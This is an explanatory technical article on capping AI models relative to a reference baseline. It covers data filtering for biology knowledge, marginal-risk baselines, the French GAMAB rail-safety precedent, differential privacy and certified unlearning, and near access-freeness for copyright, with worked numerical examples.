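# Capping AI knowledge relative to a reference model

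## What it means to cap a model against a reference

A relative cap is a rule that an AI system may exceed a named baseline by no more than a stated amount. Suppose a regulator asks a developer to show that its new model knows no more virology than a model trained without virology papers. The developer gives both models the same questions, and the new model passes if it scores no higher than the other. Nobody has to decide how much virology is too much. An absolute threshold would instead require the new model to score below a fixed level, such as 30%, whatever any other model scores.

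Something close to the virology-free model exists. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, some on a full dataset and others on a version without documents that looked relevant to biological weapons. The stricter of their two filters removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training. They tested the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test with four options per question. Random guessing earns 25%, but they found that always picking the longest answer earns 46%. A model with no knowledge of virology could therefore exceed the 30% threshold by favoring long answers. Comparing a model with the virology-free one reduces this problem, because both can favor long answers, and the effect cancels out to the extent that they do so equally.

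The weakness of a relative cap is that it is only as safe as its baseline. If the filter missed some papers, the virology-free model has some virology knowledge, and the new model may have it too without breaking the rule.

### How a language model assigns probabilities

Most of the caps in use or under study apply to large language models. Such a model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, a large set of adjustable numbers. Training starts with random parameters and adjusts them after each passage of text to make the actual next tokens slightly more probable. O'Brien and colleagues trained their 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. What a model learns about viruses is spread across its parameters along with everything else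 it learns, so removing that knowledge after training is harder than leaving the papers out of the training data.

Multiplying the step-by-step probabilities gives the probability of a whole text:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

These products get very small, so researchers usually work with logarithms. A text with probability $P$ corresponds to $-\log_2 P$ bits. If one model gives a sentence the probability 1/4 and another gives it 1/32, the two differ by three bits, or a factor of $2^3=8$. Near access-freeness is a cap on this kind of gap. It guarantees that a model's outputs stay within $k$ bits of those of a model that never saw a given work. Perplexity, a related measure, is two raised to the average number of bits per token, so a low value means the model predicted the text well. O'Brien and colleagues used perplexity to score a harder version of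 their test. They hid the list of options and computed the perplexity of each answer separately, with a correction for length.

To write text, the program draws a next token according to the probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats. The same prompt can therefore produce different replies, so comparing two models strictly means comparing two distributions of replies. Training is also random, because the starting parameters and the order of the data are random. Two runs on identical data produce somewhat different models, so "a model trained without virology papers" describes a family of models.

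People can change what a finished model does in two ways that matter for caps. They can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset, and this changes its parameters. They can also put text into the prompt, which changes the probabilities of everything that follows but not the parameters. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, can do both.

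### The five parts of a relative cap

Write $q$ for whatever the rule compares and $\tau$ for the tolerance, meaning how far above the baseline a system may go. A relative cap then has the form

$$q(\text{new model})-q(\text{baseline})\le\tau,$$

while an absolute threshold is $q(\text{new model})\le c$ for some fixed $c$. As long as the baseline stands still and someone can measure it, a relative cap is just an absolute threshold with $c=q(\text{baseline})+\tau$. The two come apart when the baseline moves, or when nobody can measure it well.

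A cap based on a reference model means little unless it specifies that model's size and the rest of its training, as well as the data left out. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), researchers left all viral proteins out of the training data of models that predict protein sequences much as ordinary language models predict words. The loss of performance on viral tasks grew steadily with model size. A cap at the level of "a model without viral data" therefore lowers performance on these tasks more for large models than for small ones.

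The quantity compared can range from a property of the model to its effects in the world. Some guarantees limit the influence of particular training data. Others compare output probabilities, as in the example with bits. Test scores are the most common choice for whole models. Trials with people compare success rates to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the baseline tools. The quantity furthest from the model itself is risk, and the risk a model adds to the baseline's is called marginal risk.

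With a tolerance of zero, a developer whose model knows exactly as much as the reference would fail about half the time, because test scores vary by chance. The cleaned-up version of O'Brien and colleagues' test has 868 questions. On a test of that length, a score near 30% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 2.2 points if the models' mistakes are unrelated. The tolerance also has to be either a difference or a ratio, and the choice matters for risk. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) want the increase in risk stated in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

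Enforcement is any method that makes the inequality hold. A developer can filter the data before training. It can also add noise during training, as methods for differential privacy do. Differential privacy guarantees that adding or removing one record barely changes the probability of any output. A third option is unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen chosen data. Finally, the developer can leave the model as it is and delay its release until it passes the tests, in which case the cap depends entirely on those tests.

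The last part to specify is the rule for updating the baseline, which is also the easiest to forget. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, describes two options in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). A developer can permanently fix the baseline at a date such as 2023, or it can count whatever is already available when the new model comes out. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls these the pre-AI and post-AI baselines and notes that developers are inconsistent about which one they mean. The difference is large. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that overall risk could grow exponentially if existing models are used as the baseline.

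### The baselines in use

Companies already use several baselines. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, a company's own previous model and a competitor's model. Research on unlearning adds the retrained model, which developers train from scratch on everything except the data they want removed.

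| Baseline | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Retrained model | What would this model be like if it had never seen the chosen data? |
| Developer's previous model | What does this release add to what the company already offers? |
| Competitor's model | What does it add to what people can already get elsewhere? |
| Tools of a past year | How much more can people do now than before modern AI systems? |
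| Human performance | Does the system do better or worse than the people who do the task today? |

A model can pass against one reference and fail against another. A new release that barely improves on last year's model may still be far more capable than the tools of 2023. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists the lack of a shared baseline among the field's unsolved problems, since two companies can both report a small marginal risk and mean different things by it.

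### Why developers compare instead of setting a limit

Older industries do set limits on risk itself. Koessler and colleagues cite American aviation, where failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. They also cite the British nuclear industry, where it is unacceptable for a plant to expose a member of the public to a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000. Engineers can use these limits because they have records of how often parts fail.

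AI developers have few past incidents to count, and the harms they worry about most are rare and very large, which makes them hard to estimate in any field. Koessler and colleagues point out that the relevant information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which hold the intelligence on who might want to attack and where society is vulnerable. Williams and colleagues conclude that a comparison can be informative even when the absolute probabilities remain uncertain.

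Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) take this reasoning furthest in *MARIA*. They define marginal risk as $\Delta R=R_{\text{new}}-R_{\text{baseline}}$ and then try to judge the difference without estimating either term. In their example, two people in an office score each application, and a language model is to replace one of them. Nobody knows an application's correct score, so the old system's error rate can't be measured. But evaluators can still check whether the new system gives inconsistent scores more often than the old one when the wording changes slightly. This approach assumes that the existing system's risk is acceptable, as Chen and colleagues state openly. They add that people have rarely measured that risk, and usually accept such systems because nothing has gone badly wrong yet or because no better alternative exists.

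The claim that differences are easier to measure holds well for test scores, where both models answer the same questions with the same faults, but less well for risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk of each scenario without language models, using historical frequencies, case studies and expert judgement, and only then adds the models. Anyone who wants to quantify marginal risk has to make that first estimate, which carries much of the uncertainty that the comparison was meant to avoid. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most current evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools and proprietary models.

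### GAMAB, the precedent from rail safety

European transport regulators have used a relative cap for years. It is called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good") or GAME, with *équivalent* in place of *aussi bon*. A 2017 French decree requires every new metro, tram or similar system to be at least as safe overall as existing comparable ones. In the terms used above, the baseline is a working transport system, the quantity is the level of safety, and the tolerance is zero.

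STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), a guide from the French state's technical service for ski lifts and guided transport, sets conditions for an engineer who wants to show that a system is safe by comparing it with a reference system. The reference system must have run for at least two years without an accident or near-accident that revealed a safety defect. It must be of the same kind, such as a metro for a metro, and the state's inspectors must accept it. Matching a system with an unsatisfactory safety record is not grounds for permission to operate. If technical standards have moved on since the reference system opened, the engineer must list every gap and either close it or justify it, so the baseline tightens as the state of the art improves.

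STRMTG also limits the trade-offs that "overall" allows. Builders may not take credit for lives saved on the road when a new tram line draws people out of their cars, which are more dangerous, because allowing this would make future systems less safe. They also may not offset a higher chance of derailment with fewer accidents to single pedestrians, though they may make up for one weak component with a stronger one elsewhere.

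Some projects have no suitable reference system. For a truly new design, STRMTG requires an explicit analysis of the risks against a safety target set in advance, which is in effect an absolute standard. Similarly, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system have no baseline in the usual sense. If the comparison is with a world without such systems, the baseline risk is zero and the marginal risk is the whole risk.

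A French rail inspector also accepts the reference tram because it has a good record, while a competitor's AI model may serve as a baseline merely because it is on the market. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* criticizes this kind of baseline with the example of a laboratory whose poor security gives it a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Finding a second laboratory that is just as careless does not excuse the first. This seems right about what should be permitted, but one can still measure how much risk a model adds without agreeing that the existing level is acceptable.

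### Knowledge, capability and risk

Capping a model's knowledge, capability or risk does not necessarily cap the other two. The virology example concerns knowledge, which is the facts a model can produce from its parameters. Capability is what the model can do with the text and tools available to it. Risk is the likelihood and severity of harm in the world.

O'Brien and colleagues directly showed the gap between knowledge and capability. They wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models had not memorised the information about dangerous biology, but they could use it to answer well when the prompt included the abstract. A filtered model with a search tool might therefore pass a cap on knowledge and still do much of what the cap was meant to prevent. Conversely, a model that does well on the test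 may not be able to give real help with a weapon. The test measures facts related to biological threats, and such help may take other skills, such as reading images or using tools over many steps.

The link from capability to risk is just as loose. Koessler and colleagues call capability an imperfect proxy, since risk also depends on how many people want to do harm, how able they are to do it, and how well society has prepared. Sometimes a capability adds little risk. O'Brien and colleagues remark that if a search tool can find the harmful text, a person could use the tool without the model, so the model probably offers limited uplift. Risk can also rise when capability does not. Suppose a company releases a model that is as capable as a rival's and as prone to giving bad medical advice. The new model passes any capability cap that uses the rival's model as the baseline. But Williams and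 colleagues argue that this sort of harm grows with the number of people exposed, and the new model brings in users that the rival's never reached.

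## What differential privacy guarantees and how far the comparison holds

Statistics offices had to limit what people could learn from their data long before AI developers did. These offices publish figures about a population but must not expose the individuals in it. In 1977 the Swedish statistician Tore Dalenius proposed the strict goal that access to a database should not let anyone learn anything about a person that they could not have learned without it.

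### Why Dalenius's goal fails

In *Differential Privacy* (2006), Cynthia Dwork of Microsoft Research proved that no useful database can meet this goal once an attacker has outside information. In her example, the exact height of Terry Gross, an American radio host, is secret, and a database gives the average heights of women of different nationalities. The attacker has heard that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That remark reveals very little on its own, but an attacker who can also look up the average can work out her exact height.

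The general proof follows the same pattern. A useful database gives answers that the analyst did not already know. Someone who knows those answers can turn them into a random-looking key, encrypt a secret about a person with it, and give the result to the attacker. The encrypted secret is meaningless to the attacker until they use the database to rebuild the key. Adding a little noise to the answers doesn't prevent this, because some methods of building keys tolerate small errors.

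Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, admit that this attacker is "arguably contrived" but conclude that "the obstacle is usefulness itself". Encryption avoids the problem because the recipient has a key that the eavesdropper lacks, but with a database, the analyst and the attacker may be the same person.

The attacker learns Gross's height even if she isn't in the database, so deleting her record would not have protected her. This led Dwork to promise instead that any outcome should be almost equally likely whether or not a given person's record is included. A harmful disclosure can still happen, but the person's own record will not be the cause. Dwork describes this as a move from absolute guarantees to relative ones, though Dalenius's goal already involved a comparison with someone who has no access to the database. Dwork changed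 the baseline to the same database minus one record, and she allowed a small tolerance where Dalenius had allowed none.

### The definition

A randomized program $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if

$$P[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

for all datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and for every set $S$ of possible outputs. The program might publish a statistic or train a language model. $P$ is the probability over the program's own random choices. $S$ can be any outcome someone might care about, such as "the published count is above 110" or "the trained model completes this sentence with Anna's phone number".

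One record can multiply a probability by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, where $e$ is about 2.718. This factor is 1.105 for $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 2.72 for $\varepsilon=1$. Since $D$ and $D'$ can trade places, one record also can't divide a probability by more than this factor. Dwork's original definition has no $\delta$, which later versions add as a small allowance for cases in which the limit fails to hold. For a large dataset, $\delta$ has to be very small, because a program that published one complete record, picked at random from a million, would satisfy the definition with $\varepsilon=0$ and $\delta=10^{-6}$.

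Suppose a hospital wants to publish how many of its patients smoke. The true number is 100 without Anna and 101 with her. The hospital adds symmetric random noise whose probability falls exponentially with its size. Dwork proved that noise with a scale of $1/\varepsilon$ is enough for a count, because one person changes a count by at most one. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, the scale is 10. The chance that the published number exceeds 110 is then $\tfrac12e^{-1.0}=18.4\%$ without Anna and $\tfrac12e^{-0.9}=20.3\%$ with her. The ratio is $e^{0.1}\approx1.105$, the most that $\varepsilon=0.1$ allows. If an insurer raised its prices whenever the published number exceeded 110, including Anna would make a price increase about two percentage points more likely.

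### Repeated releases and groups

If the hospital answers the same question 100 times with fresh noise, an analyst can average the answers. The typical error then falls from about 14 patients to 1.4, which is nearly small enough to tell whether Anna is in the data. Differential privacy accounts for this by adding up the values of $\varepsilon$ over releases, a property called composition. A hundred answers at 0.1 each add up to 10, and $e^{10}$ is about 22,000. A data holder can therefore fix a total budget for $\varepsilon$ in advance, subtract each release's value from it, and stop when it runs out.

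The sum of the privacy losses is a worst case, and good design often avoids it. Dwork gives the example of a table that divides people into categories. Each person appears in only one cell, so the whole table uses only as much of the privacy budget as a single question, even though it answers one question per cell.

A similar limit applies to what the records of $k$ people reveal together. If their records are removed one at a time, each removal changes a probability by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so the limit for the group is $e^{k\varepsilon}$. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is 1.49 for a household of four and about 22,000 for a village of a hundred. Dwork expected the protection to break down as groups grow and did not consider this a defect, because the purpose of a statistical database is to reveal facts about large groups.

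### From privacy to unlearning

Differential privacy limits the influence of every record in advance, whereas unlearning starts with a request to remove particular records. *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) opens with an email from the UK Biobank, a medical database of half a million people, telling researchers that some participants had withdrawn. The researchers could delete those participants' records, but many had already trained models on the data.

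Ginart and colleagues required a deletion method to produce models with exactly the same probability distribution as retraining without the deleted record. Retraining always meets this requirement, so the difficulty is meeting it with less computation. They did this for k-means, which sorts data points into $k$ clusters around central points. One of their two algorithms rounds each center to a grid. Deleting one point from a large cluster barely moves the cluster's average, so the rounded center usually stays the same. The algorithm retrains only when a rounded center would change. On six datasets, their algorithms were on average more than 100 times faster than retraining after each request.

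Exact equality is impractical for most models. In *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) replaced it with Dwork's inequality, which requires a model after removal to be $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-indistinguishable from a retrained one. For every set of models, the probability that removal produces a model in the set must be at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the probability that retraining does, plus $\delta$, and vice versa. They explain that having similar parameters isn't enough. In some simple models, a parameter is exactly zero unless a certain record was in the training data. Even if removal shrinks that parameter almost to zero, anyone who looks at it can tell that the record was there.

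Their method estimates what the parameters would have been without the record and changes them to those values in one step. Random noise added during the original training hides the small error that remains. Each removal adds to the error, and when the total exceeds what the noise can hide, the developer has to retrain. On a task of recognizing scenes in photographs, Guo and colleagues accepted a drop in accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3% so that they could remove over 10,000 images before retraining.

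*Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021) changes the baseline slightly. It compares the unlearned model with a retrained model that has also gone through the unlearning program, with nothing to delete. Developers then don't have to add noise to a model before anyone asks for a deletion. But a program that replaced every model with the same blank one would satisfy this definition, so the paper also measures deletion capacity, which is how many records a program can delete while the model stays accurate on new data.

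For a dataset of $n$ records and a model with $d$ parameters, their methods can delete up to about $n/d^{1/4}$ records. A method that relies on differential privacy alone, and ignores which records it has to delete, can delete only about $n/\sqrt d$. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, with a million records and 10,000 parameters, their methods can delete 100,000 records, while differential privacy alone can delete 10,000. Huang and Canonne (2023) later worked out the exact limits of the second approach in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*.

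These proofs don't cover language models. Guo's and Sekhari's both require a convex loss, meaning that the error that training minimizes is shaped like a bowl. Going downhill from anywhere in a bowl leads to the same lowest level, so we can calculate what retraining would do. The error of a neural network has many valleys, and removing data can send training into a different one. Guo and colleagues cover the common case in which a simple model sits on top of a neural network trained on public data, but then only the simple model unlearns anything.

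### From one record to a whole field

In the earlier example, a regulator wants to limit a model's knowledge of virology. The developer could train the model with differential privacy on a dataset that includes 1,000 virology papers. The guarantee covers the difference between this model and one trained on 999 of those papers. The two models may be almost identical and both know a great deal of virology.

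The group rule does give a comparison with the virology-free model, but the limit is too loose to cap knowledge. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ per paper, the limit for 1,000 papers is a factor of $e^{100}$, a number with 44 digits. If the virology-free model answers a question correctly 10% of the time, the limit passes 100% at the 24th paper and no longer restricts how often the trained model can answer correctly. A factor of $e^{100}$ is about 144 bits, so it still restricts the exact reproduction of long, improbable passages. Restricting such reproduction is closer to the aim of near access-freeness than to capping what a model knows.

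The developer could reduce $\varepsilon$ to 0.0001 per paper, which would bring the limit for the whole field back to $e^{0.1}$. But in the hospital example, this would require noise with a scale of 10,000 patients. That much noise hides any group of 1,000 records on any subject, so the model would lose harmless subjects of the same size along with virology.

Differential privacy also conflicts with the regulator's purpose. A private database is meant to let analysts learn facts about a population, such as the average height of Lithuanian women. The equivalent in virology is a finding that many papers repeat, such as which mutations help a virus spread. Differential privacy allows a model to learn such a finding because it doesn't depend on any one paper, but the regulator wants to keep it out of the model.

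The comparison is still useful. A regulator can ask how the distribution of a model's outputs would change if the developer had repeated the same training without certain data, and can define those data as the entire field instead of one record. The running budget also applies. If a developer releases five updates and each exceeds the one before by the full tolerance, the last exceeds the original baseline by five tolerances. Composition accounts for this by adding each step to a common total. For differential privacy, a theorem shows that this total is a valid limit on the combined effect. Nobody has such a theorem for test scores or risk, so a budget for those would be a rule that regulators choose.

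### Language models with a privacy guarantee

When Google released VaultGemma in 2025, the one-billion-parameter model was the largest open-weight language model trained with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes 100,000 training steps. In each step, the training program calculates how each of roughly 518,000 text sequences would change the parameters, shrinks any change that is too large, averages the changes and adds noise. Accounting software tracks the accumulated privacy loss, which comes to $\varepsilon\le2.0$ and $\delta\le1.1\times10^{-10}$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. An outcome with a probability of 1% when a given sequence is left out of the training data could therefore have a probability of up to 7.4% when it is included.

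The protected record here is a sequence, and identical copies count as separate records. Some documents could enter the training data up to seven times. The group rule raises the limit for seven copies of one sequence to $e^{14}$, or about 1.2 million, so the formal guarantee is weak even for a single document repeated that often.

In practice the model seems to memorize little. Sinha and colleagues gave it the first 50 tokens of about a million training excerpts and found that it never reproduced the next 50, even approximately. All the earlier Gemma models did so at a detectable rate. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi object that this test fits the guarantee for single records but probably misses the sequences that the model is most likely to have memorized.

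Training with differential privacy makes a model much less capable. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, VaultGemma scored 11.2%. Gemma 3, a model of the same size trained without differential privacy, scored 39.8%, and GPT-2, from 2019, scored 6.0%. Sinha and colleagues estimate that VaultGemma is about as useful overall as ordinary models from five years earlier.

A cap on knowledge also depends on which facts disappear. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had the same three models write Wikipedia articles from the articles' titles. Another language model then split each generated article into claims and checked them against the real article. The table gives the average percentage of claims that were correct.

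| Articles | Gemma 3 (not private) | VaultGemma (private) | GPT-2 XL (not private, 2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI products and topics | 51.9 | 43.2 | 27.7 |
| Science topics | 50.4 | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Random older articles | 26.6 | 22.0 | 17.6 |

Most of the AI topics did not exist when GPT-2's training data ended. VaultGemma's clear lead on them suggests that it learned about subjects that many documents discuss, although some of the lead may come from five years of general improvements in training. VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2 on the science articles, even though those articles were probably in its training data and not in GPT-2's. Privacy noise removed some knowledge in each group, but the method did not target any particular subject.

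Ramesh and colleagues also tested how often a model must see a fact to learn it. They trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, in 15 passes through the data. Without noise, a model with ordinary pretraining learned facts that appeared once per pass. With $\varepsilon=30$, it needed 60 appearances per pass, and with $\varepsilon$ at 13 or below, it learned none, even after 900 appearances in total.

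The group rule does not predict this result. If each of the 60 copies counts as a record, the limit at $\varepsilon=13$ is $e^{780}$, which allows perfect recall. Noise can therefore suppress far more than the theorem guarantees, but a developer who relied on that extra suppression would need evidence from tests. The experiment was also small, with five facts at each frequency, and the literature of a scientific field can repeat its main findings far more than 60 times.

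### Certified unlearning today

Unlearning suits a knowledge cap better in one respect, because the developer chooses what to remove and can choose a whole field. But a cap may require removing more data than the theory seems to allow. The stricter filter of O'Brien and colleagues removed 8.42% of the documents. If Sekhari's formulas applied to a model of the same size, 6.9 billion parameters, they would allow deletion of about 0.35% of the data, or 0.001% with differential privacy alone, ignoring constants. The comparison is rough because the formulas assume a convex loss. They also require the model to stay accurate on the original mix of data, including virology, while a knowledge cap is supposed to make it worse at virology. The theory was designed for deleting scattered personal records, which should leave the model's abilities intact.

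Researchers have since extended the proofs. *Rewind-to-Delete* (2024) presents a certified method for nonconvex functions, which include the training losses of neural networks. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) deals with models that have many parameters relative to their data. Its guarantee covers the removal of any set of up to $m$ records, but only for a collection of datasets that includes the real one with probability at least $1-\phi$. A regulator who relies on such a certificate therefore accepts a small chance that it does not apply to the data at hand. None of these results certifies that a large language model has lost a field of knowledge.

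Unlearning also has a limit that better algorithms can't remove. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) studies the case in which someone has only the trained model and the examples to forget. It shows that different datasets can produce the same model but require very different results after the same deletion. For example, suppose a "model" stores only the largest number in its data. The datasets {3, 10} and {9, 10} both produce 10. After 10 is deleted, the correct answer is 3 for the first dataset and 9 for the second, but no one can tell from the stored 10 which dataset was used.

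People who download an open-weight model are in this position if they have a list of the virology papers but not the rest of the training data. For some learning methods, no amount of computing power would let them work out the baseline. Radić and colleagues conclude that a model built for this kind of unlearning may have to keep more information about its training data than an ordinarily trained model does, so a developer would have to plan for the comparison before training.

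## Keeping outputs close to a model that never saw the material

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change a model. A novelist who worries that a chatbot will reprint her book is concerned more narrowly with the text it writes. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, proposed near access-freeness (NAF) to address this concern. To prove infringement in the United States, a plaintiff must show that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar. NAF therefore compares a model that had access to the work with one that did not.

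### The definition

For each copyrighted work $C$, the developer names a "safe" model that trained without access to $C$. The simplest choice is a model retrained on everything except $C$. A model $p$ is $k$-NAF if, for every work $C$ and every prompt $x$,

$$\Delta\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\text{safe}_C(\cdot\mid x)\big)\le k.$$

Here $\Delta$ is a divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and $k$ is the tolerance in bits.

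Vyas and colleagues work with two divergences. The maximum divergence is the largest value of $\log_2\frac{p(y\mid x)}{\text{safe}_C(y\mid x)}$ over all the outputs $y$ that $p$ can produce. If it is at most $k$, then $p(y\mid x)\le 2^k\,\text{safe}_C(y\mid x)$ for every single output. Adding this up over any set $E$ of outputs gives

$$p(E\mid x)\le 2^{k}\,\text{safe}_C(E\mid x).$$

$E$ could be the set of all texts similar enough to the novel to infringe its copyright. If the safe model writes such a text with probability $2^{-100}$ and $k$ is 10, then $p$ does so with probability at most $2^{-90}$. But if a user pastes a page of the novel into the prompt and asks for it back, the safe model will copy it, so the cap allows $p$ to copy it as well. Vyas and colleagues think this is reasonable, since people don't blame a word processor for the text a user pastes into it.

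The other measure, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, averages the same logarithm over the outputs that $p$ writes, so it can be small even if the logarithm is very large for a rare output. Suppose a model reprints a protected text once in 100 replies and otherwise behaves exactly like the safe model, which would write that text with probability $2^{-100}$. The maximum divergence is about 93 bits, but the KL divergence is only 0.92 bits. A limit of 0.92 bits on the maximum divergence would keep the probability of copying below $2^{-99}$. Vyas and colleagues can prove a similar bound for KL only if the logarithm is rarely far from its average, and they have to add to the bound the probability that it is.

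### Building a model that meets the limit

A developer can't train a separate safe model for each of millions of works. Vyas and colleagues need only two models:

1. Remove duplicates, so that each copyrighted work appears in only one document.
2. Split the documents into two halves and train a model on each, $q_1$ and $q_2$. Every work is missing from at least one half, so the model trained on that half can serve as the safe model for it.
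3. For each possible output, take the smaller of the two models' probabilities.
4. Divide by the total, $Z$, so that the results add up to one: $p(y\mid x)=\min\{q_1(y\mid x),q_2(y\mid x)\}/Z(x)$.

In an example with a three-word vocabulary, the first half of the data contains a poem in which the next word is "vermilion", and $q_1$ has partly memorized the poem.

| Next word | $q_1$ | $q_2$ | Smaller | Output $p$ |
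|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.50 |
| blue | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| vermilion | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.17 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |

The probability of "vermilion" falls from a half to a sixth. The safe model for the poem, $q_2$, gives the word a probability of 0.1, so the combined model's probability is $1/0.6\approx1.67$ times as high, a difference of 0.74 bits.

This factor depends only on how much the two models disagree. The total variation distance between them is $TV=\tfrac12\sum_y|q_1(y)-q_2(y)|$, which is 0.4 in the example. The smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half their difference, so adding up the smaller probabilities gives $Z=1-TV$. No output of $p$ can exceed $q_1/Z$ or $q_2/Z$, and therefore

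$$k=\log_2\frac{1}{1-TV}.$$

If a work may appear in up to $m$ documents, the developer splits the data into $m+1$ parts so that at least one part does not contain the work.

In a variant of the method, a program samples from a model trained on all the data and rejects any output that is more probable under that model than under a safe model by more than a chosen number of bits. Vyas and colleagues tried this on an image generator whose training data contained many copies of two particular pictures. With a threshold of 500 bits, the program rejected 3.5% of the images, and none of 2,000 samples from the filtered model copied either picture. The researchers estimate that a safe model would produce a given picture of this kind with a probability of about $2^{-7680}$, so copying remains extremely unlikely even with a tolerance of 500 bits.

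### How length uses up the tolerance

Per-token tolerances add up over a text. If a model may exceed the safe model by one bit per token, the total can reach 100 bits over 100 tokens. For a 100-token text that the safe model would write with probability $2^{-100}$, the bound becomes $2^{100}\times2^{-100}=1$, so the model could reprint the text every time and stay within the cap.

Protection therefore depends on whether the tolerance per token is smaller than each token's improbability under the safe model, measured in bits. Vyas and colleagues trained two language models with 350 million parameters each on separate halves of a web dataset. Their method needed an average of 0.228 bits per token, while the average uncertainty about a token was about 3.2 bits. At those rates, a passage of 100 tokens has a total tolerance of about 23 bits and an improbability of about 320 bits.

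These averages come from ordinary web text. When one model has memorized a passage, it gives each next word a probability close to 1 and the other model doesn't, so the gap is likely to be widest where protection matters most. Vyas and colleagues call their extrapolation from single tokens to whole texts crude.

### Copying within the rules

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Aloni Cohen, 2025) proves, with two constructions, that a model can satisfy NAF and still let people copy its training data word for word.

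One way the combined model can still copy involves the step that divides by $Z$. Suppose that $q_1$ contains a lookup table and answers "vermilion" with certainty when a prompt describes the ideas of the poem without quoting it. The other model gives that word a probability of 0.001. Taking the smaller probability for each word gives 0 for "red", 0 for "blue" and 0.001 for "vermilion". Dividing by the total raises 0.001 to 1, so the combined model always copies. The theorem of Vyas and colleagues still holds because $k$ can vary with the prompt. Here $k$ is about 10 bits, enough to turn one chance in 1,000 into a certainty.

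Cohen's other construction works even if $k$ is tiny and the same for every prompt. The safe model answers every prompt with a fair coin flip. The trained model answers prompt number $j$ with a coin slightly biased toward heads if the $j$-th bit of the training data is 1 and toward tails if it is 0. For $k=0.1$, the favored side can come up 53.6% of the time. One answer reveals almost nothing, but the majority of 1,000 answers matches the bit about 99% of the time. A user who asks about every bit often enough can rebuild the whole dataset, because the definition limits each reply separately and doesn't limit the total, as a privacy budget would.

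Nobody would train a model this way by accident, so the proofs show that NAF is too weak a definition, not that real models leak this much. Cohen also describes an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi on a real image generator with NAF-style protection. When they repeatedly entered the original caption of a protected picture and kept the closest match, the chance of infringement rose from 0.40% to 13.64%. Their program differed from the published algorithm, and Cohen treats the result as strong evidence but not proof.

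Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann object on legal grounds that a defendant who copied a work can't escape liability by showing that they might have produced the same thing without it. Cohen agrees, arguing that any protection NAF offers comes from making similar outputs rare, and that the comparison with a model that lacked access isn't a defense in itself.

### Blameless users and clean rooms

Cohen's replacement compares what a person produces after using the model as much as they like. It borrows from the technology industry's "clean room" practice, in which a company that wants to build a compatible product gives its engineers a description of a rival's product but never the product itself, so whatever they make is their own work.

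In Cohen's version, the clean room contains a model trained without the work $C$ or anything derived from it. A user is $\beta$-blameless if, in the clean room, they would produce something substantially similar to a protected work with probability at most $\beta$, whatever they already know. A training method is $(\kappa,\beta)$-clean if every $\beta$-blameless user copies with probability at most $\kappa$ when using the real model. Someone who types in a novel from memory isn't blameless, because they would copy it in the clean room too.

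Differential privacy can provide this guarantee, since its inequality covers anything a person does with the trained model, including asking it a million questions. The data must be "golden", meaning that no two documents derive from the same copyrighted work. For a dataset that draws on $N$ copyrighted works, Cohen proves that training is clean whenever

$$\kappa\ge(e^{\varepsilon}N+1)\beta+N\delta.$$

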